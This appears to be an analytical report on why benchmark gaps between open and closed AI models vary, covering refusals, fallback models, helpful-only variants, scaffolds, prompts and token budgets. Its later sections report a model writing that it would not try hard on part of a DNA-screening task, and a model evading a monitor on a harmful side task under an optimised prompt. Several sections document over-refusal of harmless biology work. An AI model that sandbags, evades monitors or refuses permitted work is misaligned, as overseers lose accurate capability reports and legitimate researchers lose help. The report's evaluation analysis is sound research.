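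Refusals can change a closed model's score a great deal on a hard test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on SRE Bench, a software test, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks that helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.9% with their help and 10.7% with those tasks counted as failures. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%, and that the combination passed only 16% of the rest. The same run can therefore yield a score of 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on how those 195 tasks are treated. The filter may have caught the harder tasks, or the fallback models may have been much weaker, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which. A biology test hard enough to distinguish the newest models could show the same spread.

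Averages over many subjects hide the effect of refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score by 38 points on GPQA, but only from 75.14% to 74.92% on the Vals Index, which combines several tests of professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, as Fable 5's own. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks in the firm's overall index, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it answered 9% of the tasks, and Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8's own score. If Opus 4.8 answered those tasks with its usual accuracy on the exam, it contributed about four of the 53 points. That is a modest error for a general ranking, but the fallback rate on the biology questions alone may be far higher.

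Testers may not notice the switch. In Anthropic's apps, including the Claude Code scaffold, a flagged prompt went to Opus 4.8 automatically, and only a separate log entry recorded the change. Through the API, the same prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had turned the fallback on. If two testers ran identical questions on the same day, one could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 and the other a refusal.

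In long tasks, a refusal may come only after the model has done part of the work. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 in 10,552 runs. On its biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost at once, which suggests that a filter had reacted to the request itself. On its other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis. In those later refusals, the model had already executed a median of four commands and written a median of about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of them, it had opened a file in a format common for gene-activity data.

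Fable 5.1 finished none of LatchBio's longest tasks without a refusal. Task length could explain part of this, because if a filter had a 5% chance of stopping a model at each step, the model would finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Refusals are therefore likely to distort agent tests more than question sets, even when the work is equally sensitive. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model to avoid losing progress, which is sensible for researchers, but in a test it produces a result that combines the work of two models.

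### Why the same model has many refusal rates

Every scoring rule depends on r, which is not a fixed property of a model. SecureBio, the RefusalBench team and LatchBio separately tested GPT-5.5 in the spring and summer of 2026. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine research tasks, which experts adapted from published work, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio ran these tasks, as a benchmark called BioSecBench-Refusal, on 16 combinations of model and scaffold.

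| Tester | Version of GPT-5.5 | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Pre-release, filter off | Virology Capabilities Test | 0% |
| SecureBio | Pre-release, filter off | World Class Bio | 4.9% |
| SecureBio | Pre-release, filter off | ABC-Bench screening task | 23%, wholly or partly |
| LatchBio | Public | Routine research tasks | 40% by the filter, 4% by the model |
| Weidener and colleagues | Public | Protein design, harmless human targets | 58% |
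| Marshall and colleagues | Public | Harmless biology prompts | about 2% at most |
| Marshall and colleagues | Public | Dangerous prompts | 67% in May, 52% in July |

Part of the spread comes from how the models were accessed. For most of LatchBio's 16 combinations, the provider's filter blocked more requests than the model declined. A blocked request doesn't show what the model would have done.

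Weidener and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, reached a similar view of its models. After they adjusted for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Claude models as for the others. The plausible range is wide, from 6 to 78, because only four of the models came from Anthropic. Of the Claude refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy, which looks more like a standard filter response than a case-by-case decision. The researchers therefore treat the difference in odds as a measurement of Anthropic's service and not of the models' parameters.

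A model's refusal rate can depend as much on the scaffold as on the provider. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a scaffold called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 instead refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all of LatchBio's benchmarks outside biosecurity. A tester who uses one scaffold for every model to be fair may therefore unknowingly raise or lower a model's refusal rate by about 30 percentage points.

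Customers of the same provider can also face different filters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from the publisher of The Batch, presents Opus 5 as an answer to complaints that Fable 5 often refused harmless science questions. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. A score from an ordinary account may therefore differ from the score a verified laboratory would get.

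RefusalBench gives the clearest evidence that wording also affects refusals. Its 141 prompts come in groups of three that ask for the same work on a harmless human protein, on a protein from a more serious pathogen, and on one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. On the same prompts, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, with GPT-5.5 at 65.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless versions and all of the riskiest ones. GPT-5.5, however, refused slightly more of the harmless versions than of those involving a more serious pathogen.

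LatchBio found a correlation of 0.91 across models between refusal rates on its routine tasks and on its concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards. LatchBio attributes this to filters that react to the surface wording of a request. If that is right, the questions refused in a biology test are the ones that sound dangerous, whether or not they are.

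The tester's own instructions can also affect refusals. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternatives to the standing instruction that precedes each question, using 36 of their prompts and five models. Refusal rates for the two Claude models moved by at most 6.7 points. For the other three, which included the open models DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large 3, they moved by between 27 and 87 points. Those three had refused almost nothing under the original instruction, so some of the alternatives must have made them refuse far more often. A sentence that a tester adds without much thought could therefore sharply lower an open model's score and widen the measured gap between open and closed models.

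The two refusal benchmarks also gave very different results for one open model. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the RefusalBench prompts, two thirds of which were not in the riskiest group, but fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Weidener and colleagues reached the non-Claude models through outside hosting services, so the difference may come from the host, the instruction, the prompts or the grading. Whatever the cause, it is unwise to use a refusal rate from one test to correct a score from another.

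The test date matters because providers can change a filter at any time without renaming the model. Marshall and colleagues first ran BioTIER on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the spring of 2026, and repeated the test on 2 July with the same prompts and grading. Gemini's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. None of its refusals came from Google's interface in the first run, but almost all did in the second. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 points and Grok's by 12, while Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two points.

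Refusal rates also change between versions of a model. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless RefusalBench prompts, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77%. Both versions refused every prompt in the riskiest group, so the stricter behaviour only hurt legitimate users.

Anthropic, by contrast, loosened Fable 5's biology filter after launch. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company initially blocked almost all biology queries so that it could release the model for other uses while refining the filter. It retrained the filter in August, and biology-related fallbacks in its products fell by about 85%. Vals AI's 55.56% figure on GPQA Diamond predates this change and probably overstates how often Fable 5 would refuse today.

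How much it overstates is unclear. The 85% refers to questions from Anthropic's customers, many of them about symptoms or schoolwork, and benchmarks contain a different mix. Anthropic still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5, and says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. LatchBio's results for Fable 5.1 a few weeks later are consistent with this. Although the improvement is large for a patient reading a lab report, it is therefore probably small for a biosecurity test, which consists mostly of subjects that Anthropic still blocks.

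There is little evidence on how often the newest closed models refuse biology questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra avoids unnecessary refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison covers harmless requests in general. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the most direct biology evidence is still SecureBio's pre-release testing, in which a single update changed how the model handled the DNA-screening task. Independent biology refusal rates for Claude Fable 5.2 are hard to find, and those for Fable 5.1 are a poor substitute because the model or its filter may differ. Anyone who compares GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 with an open model will have to count refusals when they run their own test.

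## What does a version with safeguards off measure?

Testers can ask the developer of a closed model for a version that refuses less, rather than guess how the model would have answered the questions it refused. People use "safeguards off" for three different kinds of version.

| Version | Refusals trained into the model | Provider's filters | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off | Kept | Off | Government institutes and outside evaluators |
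| Helpful-only | Trained away | Off | The developer's own staff and testers it invites |
| Vetted-customer | Kept | Relaxed in some subjects | Approved companies and researchers |

The filters-off and vetted-customer versions normally have the same parameters as the public model. A helpful-only variant has different parameters because the developer trained it differently, and that training could change more than its willingness to answer.

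### Who gets which version

CAISI had the filters-off version of three closed models for its GLM-5.2 assessment, and SecureBio had it for GPT-5.5.

Developers mostly keep helpful-only variants in-house. For the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic staff and outside specialists, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, questioned an early helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic may give its other outside evaluators a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, one without that training, or both.

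Mythos 5 is also the best-known version offered to vetted customers, but they don't all get the same one. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, would get Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted. Selected biology researchers would get it with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the hacking ones still on. A Glasswing partner who ran a virology test would therefore presumably still meet the biology filter, so readers can't tell which safeguards were on in a test of Mythos 5 unless the tester names the programme.

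Access has since widened. The trade publication R&D World described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as open by invitation to selected US organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through an expanded version of the program.

### What CAISI switched off

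The closed models in CAISI's July 2026 capability tests were Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all run with their filters off. They kept their trained refusals, as did GLM-5.2. For its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the public versions of GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus models. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 or the other open models, since a person hosting one of them would have none.

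Leaving trained refusals in place biases the measured gap only if one model declines questions that another answers. This probably made little difference to CAISI's science scores, because its science tests don't ask for anything dangerous, but it could matter a good deal on a biosecurity test. Even with OpenAI's filter off, GPT-5.5 refused part of the DNA-screening work in SecureBio's tests, and refusals like these make the gap look too small.

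GLM-5.2 was also trained to refuse some requests, which has the opposite effect, and we can't tell from CAISI's results how far the two effects cancel. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but the American models had their filters on in that comparison, so the difference reflects both training and filtering.

CAISI published no capability score for biology alone. Apart from GPQA, the closest is FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 79.0%, Opus 4.8 79.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%, each with a standard error of about three points. GLM-5.2 was about five points behind the two closed models that anyone could buy, a gap that could be due to chance, and 8.5 points behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a small group. The measured gap can depend as much on whether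 a restricted model counts as the closed frontier as on whether its filters are on. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 points and the other two by 17 and 19.

### One model in two configurations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical parameters, so a difference between their scores under the same test conditions comes from the safeguards or from chance. The scores are nearly the same on tests where the filters rarely trigger. Anthropic measured 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, and 61.7% for both on Toolathlon, a test of using office and web tools.

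The filters did interrupt Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In 20.9% of its attempts, a safety refusal handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The interruptions therefore removed 3.7 of the 5.3 points by which Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8, or 70% of the lead. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 when it was not interrupted, it would have scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 on the attempts that were. The filters seem to have triggered mostly where Mythos 5 had the largest advantage over Opus 4.8, although 3.7 points is only about 16 attempts out of 445, and chance could explain some of the gap.

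There is no equally clean pair for biology, because Anthropic reported biology scores for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is a reasonable substitute for Fable 5 as it stood at launch, since most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8.

| Test | Version of Mythos 5 tested | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Early helpful-only | 56% | 47% | 9 |
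| LABBench2, patent questions | Final | 79.8% | 68.8% | 11.0 |
| Protein structure and function | Final | 87.2% | 79.0% | 8.2 |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | Final | 66.7% | 59.6% | 7.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems human experts couldn't solve | Final | 46.1% | 40.0% | 6.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems they could solve | Final | 83.9% | 80.4% | 3.5 |
| SpatialBench Verified | Final | 69.2% | 66.6% | 2.6 |
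| SingleCellBench | Final | 59.3% | 58.2% | 1.1 |

BioMysteryBench tests whether a model can work out a biological fact from raw data, such as which gene someone disabled in a sample. SpatialBench and SingleCellBench, both from LatchBio, test how well a model analyzes gene-activity data.

Judging by these figures, a Fable 5 customer with the fallback on lost between one and eleven points in biology, roughly the same as going back to the previous model. A customer whose software stopped at a refusal lost far more. The table probably overstates the public product's performance on the virology test, because Opus 4.8 has its own filter for a narrower set of bioweapons-related requests and might not have answered everything Fable 5 passed to it.

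GPQA Diamond allows a direct comparison between Mythos 5 and an open model, though the scores come from two testers and cover three sciences. Anthropic measured Mythos 5 at 94.1%, 2.7 points above CAISI's score for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's result also supports the earlier estimate that Fable 5 would have scored about 93% if it had answered every question.

The difference between the two configurations has since shrunk on some tests. By August, Anthropic was sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Opus 5 scored 55% on the virology test and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. This three-point difference suggests that a public customer with the fallback on lost little on questions of this kind, provided that Opus 5 answered them.

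*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 raised the best Claude result on LatchBio's bioinformatics tests, which involve long analysis tasks, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The public model, Fable 5.1, often refused such tasks when LatchBio ran it, so an evaluator who compared the 77.6% with an open model's score would be measuring what approved laboratories can get from Claude.

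### Which version produced the score?

As the table shows, a score labelled "Mythos 5" can come from either of two models. The released Mythos 5 is trained to refuse some requests, and Anthropic found that these refusals made it underperform on some tests about known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore ran the virology test, two long virology tasks and the DNA-screening task on the earlier helpful-only version. The specialists who questioned the model by hand generally used that version too. Anthropic used the released version for tests that don't provoke refusals, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting whether an altered virus shell will assemble.

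Anthropic did not compare the two versions directly. It expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar", which is plausible because they come from the same model at different stages of training. But the 56% on the virology test is the score of a closely related version, not of the model Anthropic released.

It is harder to tell which version of Mythos 5.1 took which test. Anthropic states in the September card that it ran all the evaluations in its risk section on the final model, but a few pages later it states that several scores on the tests prone to refusals come from an earlier helpful-only version. The 58% could therefore come from either. According to the card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, while customers get a version whose safeguards are more permissive than Fable 5.1's.

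Changes to the test software can also move these scores. Between June and September, Anthropic rebuilt its version of the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably considers these shifts too small to matter for its risk assessment, but they are as large as the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Comparing an open model with a published closed score introduces an error of that size, even before accounting for safeguards.

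### Does helpful-only training change what a model can do?

A helpful-only variant could score below the released model's true ability if it still holds back on dangerous tasks, or if the training that removed its refusals also damaged its skills.

There is a little evidence that a model can hold back even with its safeguards off. Anthropic had another model read 2,440 records of its dangerous-capability tests, including 1,700 from the helpful-only Mythos 5 on biology, and look for refusals or deliberate underperformance. A researcher then read the nine records that scored above a threshold, eight of which came from the helpful-only version. In six of those eight, the model considered refusing but then made a proper attempt. In the other two, on the DNA-screening task, it wrote that it would not try very hard at the evasion part.

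Eight records in 1,700 is about half a percent, so even if all eight attempts had failed for this reason, the average score over the whole sample would have changed by less than half a point. The effect could be larger on the DNA-screening task, which is one of several tests. The check also would not detect a model that did worse without showing it in its reasoning or answers. Anthropic reported that the next release, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1, also occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of dangerous or dual-use biology tasks.

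There is even less evidence that removing safeguards weakens a model. Specialists who questioned the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 complained of over-optimistic plans, scaling errors and a lack of new ideas. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the released model, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant. Consistent with this, biology experts who had tried both generations rated the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 equal to or below the helpful-only Mythos 5, while the released Mythos 5.1 led on most of Anthropic's life-science benchmarks. A weaker helpful-only variant would explain why the ratings and benchmarks disagree, but so would a small panel of experts or benchmarks that miss what experts care about.

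Developers could largely settle the question by running both versions on the same harmless tests. Neither version should refuse to read a patent or analyse gene-activity data, so any difference between their scores would come from the training. If the helpful-only variant scored four points lower on these tests, an evaluator would have good reason to think that its virology score was also too low. Until a developer publishes that comparison, the error in a helpful-only score is unknown, though the hints so far suggest that the score is slightly too low.

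### Helpful-only o3 as an upper bound

OpenAI argues that the helpful-only o3 gives an upper bound on what prompting can extract from o3. Someone who gets past o3's refusals is still using o3, and has probably had to disguise the question to do it. The helpful-only version answers the plain question, so it should score at least as high as anyone who gets past the refusals by prompting.

The helpful-only variant's result is an upper bound on what misusers can get from o3 if the variant kept all of o3's ability and OpenAI's testers are at least as good as misusers at drawing it out. Even then, the result can be far above what misusers actually get.

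Anthropic's experience suggests that the distance can be large. In one of its biology tests, teams that each paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic cautions that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of expertise in both the science and the use of language models, and that performance drops quickly when the user steers the model badly. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices, who almost by definition steer badly.

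People who want to misuse a model also have to get past its filters. Anthropic reported that outsiders found no universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any request) for Fable 5's safeguards against hacking in more than 1,000 hours of trying, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. If the biology filters are as hard to break, few members of the public will get near the helpful-only version's score.

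This difference matters when someone uses the upper bound to judge a release. Suppose a new open model had scored 50% on the virology test in June 2026. It would have been six points behind the helpful-only Mythos 5 and seemed to add nothing. But most Fable 5 customers who asked about virology at launch got at best Opus 4.8, which scored 47%. For them, the open model would have scored three points higher than the closed product, and they could also have trained it further.

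The helpful-only score can also understate what the model can do. On one of the two long virology tasks, the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the older Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme rewards, and doesn't believe the model had become less able. A misuser who asked for those steps would presumably have got them. Mythos 5 also improved on most measures of the RNA design task when it got eight marked earlier attempts to learn from and a much longer time limit.

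Better prompting alone can reveal an ability that a standard test almost entirely misses. In a test of whether a model can finish a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the standard instructions but succeeded 9.2% of the time with an optimised prompt. The test didn't involve biology, but it shows that a model can attempt a task in nearly every run, with no refusals to correct for, and still score far below what it can do.

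The bound also doesn't cover someone who steals the model, because they could retrain it and might then exceed the helpful-only score. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biology capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its parameters.

These errors affect OpenAI's conclusions about gpt-oss differently. If the helpful-only o3 was under-elicited or slightly damaged, then o3 was even further ahead of gpt-oss than the scores suggest, and the finding that the closed model was stronger still holds. The claim that releasing gpt-oss would add little for misusers is less secure, because it holds only if misusers could already get most of what the helpful-only o3 offered. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss was only marginally ahead of existing open models, and that comparison doesn't depend on what anyone could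 get from o3. It supports the release decision better, provided that OpenAI worked as hard on the other open models as it did on its own.

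## How much do prompts, tools and computing budgets move the gap?

The developer of a closed model has already chosen the hardware and most of the settings, so a tester who sends the model a question gets roughly what the developer intended. An open model comes as a set of files that the tester has to get running. A mistake at that stage lowers only the open model's score, so it widens the measured gap. Prompts, tools and computing budgets affect both models and can move the gap in either direction.

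### Running a downloaded model

An open model can lose ability when its parameters are stored at lower numerical precision. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the model needs but rounds the numbers off. Companies that host open models may do this to save money. They may also limit the length of answers, add filters, or pass messages to the model in a slightly wrong format. Test results from such a host therefore depend on the host's setup as well as the model.

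CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers instead of through an interface from Z.ai or another company. It cautions that tests through those interfaces could give different results, especially on safeguards. It ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that to its customers. That is the right choice for measuring what users get, but the 16-bit version would be a safer choice for measuring latent capability, because anyone with enough hardware can run it.

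CAISI also used the settings Z.ai recommends, including the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of each word. It set GLM-5.2's reasoning to the maximum and kept the model's earlier reasoning available in later steps of a task. A tester who set the reasoning lower or discarded it between steps would have tested a weaker version of the same model.

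To check for mistakes, CAISI reran GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME (a high-school mathematics contest), for which Z.ai had published scores, and reproduced Z.ai's results. Any tester can do this check, which would catch a badly broken setup but is less likely to catch a small loss in performance. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of two points, so a match could hide a drop of two or three points, and GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by only four points on that test. Neither test involves long work with tools, where small errors have more time to build up.

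Z.ai recommends a prompt for mathematics that raised scores by 5% to 10% in CAISI's tests. It asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and contains no mathematics. Some of the gain may come from making answers easier for the grader to find. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 finished within 1.5 points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. If only GLM-5.2 had lost points without it, the gap would have been roughly 6 to 11 points. But CAISI doesn't specify whether the closed models needed the prompt as much. If they did, leaving it out would have lowered every score and barely changed the gap.

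Answer format can affect scores on biology tests too. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's coding model, Code World Model (CWM), with three other open models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta had another language model extract the intended answer before grading. A stricter grader would have marked some correct answers wrong, making the models seem to know less biology than they did.

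Meta also let every model write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, the highest limit among the four developers. With a lower limit, a model can run out of tokens while still reasoning and score zero on a question it would have answered correctly. This mostly affects models that reason at length, so a low limit can change the ranking even when it is the same for every model.

Some open models can't process the images in the Virology Capabilities Test. Meta used only the 101 text-only questions, on which gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. SecureBio's 52.0% for GPT-5.5 includes the questions with images. The two scores differ by 11 points, but they come from different sets of questions. SecureBio also reports text-only results separately, and only those should be compared with Meta's.

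### What a better prompt adds

Meta tested CWM with six system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each question. One was the default, which tells the model to reason before it responds, and another was empty. A third tells it in one line to take a deep breath and work step by step. The other three were long and cast the model as a careful biologist, an expert virologist or a panel of three specialists.

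| Test | Lowest of six | Default | No instruction | Highest of six | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 28.8% | 28.9% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 3.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 20.2% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 3.8 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 28.9% | 29.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 5.1 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in lab protocols) | 48.6% | 49.5% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 4.5 |

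The model scored highest, or tied for highest, with no instruction on three of the four tests. The expert-virologist prompt produced the lowest score on the virology test. The developer's default prompt lowered scores by two to four points compared with no instruction, so a tester who used it would have slightly understated the model's ability, whereas with GLM-5.2 the developer's prompt helped.

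These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. CWM's final virology score has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. Much of that uncertainty comes from the small number of questions, which affects all six prompts alike, so the comparison between prompts is probably more reliable than the interval suggests. It still isn't reliable enough to show that one prompt is a point or two better than another.

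The choice of open model mattered more than the choice of prompt. On the three tests from SecureBio, gpt-oss-120b beat CWM by about 15 to 17 points, three to five times the difference between the best and worst prompts. A comparison that uses a mediocre open model to represent all open models will overstate the gap by more than any prompt could correct.

Meta tested only four open models, all from 2025, so the table doesn't show whether prompting helps open or closed models more today. The results fit Liu and colleagues' finding on ABC-Bench that methodological hints helped earlier models but not later ones. Newer models seem to work out an approach without hints. If so, tuning prompts for ordinary biology questions adds a few points to either side's scores, and it distorts the gap only when the tester does it for just one side.

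### Web search and software

Search can improve results far more than a prompt can, but only on some tasks. Laurent and colleagues ran LABBench2 on leading closed models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution. The tools helped a great deal with questions answered in the text of a single research paper, patent or clinical trial. They helped less with supplementary files, probably because those come in so many formats. Questions that need a particular record from a specialised database stayed among the hardest even with tools, since the model has to navigate an unfamiliar database and tell apart entries with similar names.

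Meta saw a similar jump with open models on LitQA2, the part of LAB-Bench about research papers, when it gave them a search tool called PaperQA2. LitQA2 was the only part of LAB-Bench on which any of the four models reached the level of human experts. The search was easier than a real one because Meta had stocked the tool with every paper the questions came from, so a researcher using ordinary web search would probably see a smaller gain.

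A good tool can also hide the difference between two models, as Meta acknowledges. In DNA sequence tasks, a model without tools has to copy and edit strings of letters exactly, and Laurent and colleagues found that many errors come from this rather than from misunderstanding the biology. Once the models could run code, their scores on these tasks rose sharply and moved closer together. They call tool use a "great equalizer". Their evidence comes from closed models, but an open model that can write a short, correct script should benefit in the same way. Evaluators should therefore allow tools when comparing models' ability to complete the job, but they may need a test without tools to compare how well models understand biology.

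The measured gap widens if only the closed model has tools, which can easily happen by accident. Closed-model providers offer web search and code execution as part of their service, whereas a downloaded model has no search engine until the tester connects one. The software for running Laurent and colleagues' benchmark offers three modes: no tools, tools that run on the provider's servers, and an agent with its own isolated computer. The third is the best choice for comparing open and closed models because a self-hosted model can use it too. In the second, the tester is partly measuring the quality of the provider's search engine.

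Not having web search probably matters less on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching, than on a literature test, where it can decide the result. OpenAI let gpt-oss browse the web in its worst-case tests, so those scores aren't comparable with scores for an open model that had no internet access.

Closed models can also lose points because of the test setup. Laurent and colleagues used GPT-5.2 Pro through an interface that didn't accept the right file types, so the model scored artificially low on tasks that supplied DNA sequences as files. Someone running an open model on their own machine could have fixed this by changing the software. For other models, pasting a sequence into the prompt usually worked slightly better than attaching a file, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better on cloning tasks when given files, probably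 because the sequences often ran to 3,000 letters or more. All the models did very poorly when they had to find the sequence themselves.

### One scaffold for every model

SecureBio runs every model on ABC-Bench in the same scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. The loop comes from Inspect, a free testing toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI also used it for its agent tests. A shared scaffold may still suit one model better than another, because developers train their models to work with particular tools and formats.

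In Meta's biology tests, CWM called the Python tool in the format its developers recommend, while the other three models shared a general one. In its hacking tests, all four models had to write their commands in one plain-text format and were instructed not to use any built-in method of calling tools. Meta considers this a fair comparison that preserves performance. The rule may still lower scores more for a model trained almost entirely with its built-in method, and the only way to find out is to test that model both ways.

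A plain scaffold could favour either open or closed models. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 showed strong biological reasoning on ABC-Bench but sometimes made simple tool errors, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. A scaffold that ran each script before accepting it would have caught those errors, so the plain scaffold probably lowered GPT-5.5's score and narrowed the gap. An open model tuned by its developer for a different command format could lose just as much.

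ABC-Bench uses only one scaffold, so it can't show how much a model's score depends on the scaffold. LatchBio's comparison of Claude Code and Pi found that the scaffold had a large effect on refusal rates, but it doesn't show how the scaffold affects the quality of the work when the model doesn't refuse.

Software tests provide some evidence. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding tests when the models used similar numbers of tokens, but CAISI put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private test. Z.ai's choice of scaffold could explain part of that disagreement, and so could the use of public tests, whose problems may have been in the training data. The published scores aren't enough to separate the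 two explanations. Either way, comparing an open developer's own scores with an independent tester's scores for a closed model will tend to make the gap look too small.

### How the budget changes the gap

In August 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on a cybersecurity benchmark with different token budgets. The test clearly shows how a token budget can affect results, though it did not cover biology.

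| Token budget | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | GPT-5.5's odds of success ÷ GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 36.6% | 55.4% | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| 50 million | 76.2% | 88.1% | 11.9 | 2.3 |

With 25 times the budget, the gap shrank by more than a third, as GLM-5.2 gained 39.6 percentage points and GPT-5.5 gained 32.7. The last column suggests that the open model is not just a slower model of nearly equal ability. GPT-5.5 had fewer tasks left to gain on, so its lead in percentage points had to shrink as both models approached 100%. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) don't have that ceiling, and GPT-5.5's lead in odds stayed about the same. GLM-5.2 failed 1.4 times as often as GPT-5.5 with the small budget and twice as often with the large one.

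Percentage points are still the right measure of how many more of these tasks an attacker could complete with the closed model, and by that measure the larger budget did narrow the gap. That doesn't necessarily mean the models differ less in ability.

Unequal budgets have a much larger effect. GLM-5.2 with 50 million tokens beat GPT-5.5 with 2 million by 20.8 points, while GPT-5.5 with 50 million beat GLM-5.2 with 2 million by 51.5. A reader comparing scores from separate reports could be looking at either combination without knowing it. Even when budgets are equal, the gap depends on the budget the tester picked. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens in its hacking study was close to the low end of SaferAI's range, where the gap in points was widest.

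Testers may also count tokens differently. In an agent test, the model receives its whole history again at every step, so a plain count includes the same text many times. CAISI uses a weighted count for most of its agent tests. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts a further 2%. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 400,000 are new. A plain count gives 20.2 million. The weighted count gives 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000, which is within CAISI's one-million limit for PortBench. A budget of one million tokens from one tester can therefore allow more work than a budget of two million from another.

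A larger budget helps only models that can use it. Meta's hacking tests, which used open models from 2025 with basic tools, limited each attempt to 15 minutes because successful attempts usually finished well before then and extra time added almost nothing. But GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, more than doubled its score in SaferAI's test when it had more tokens. If newer open models are better at long tasks, a budget that was generous a year ago may now understate their abilities.

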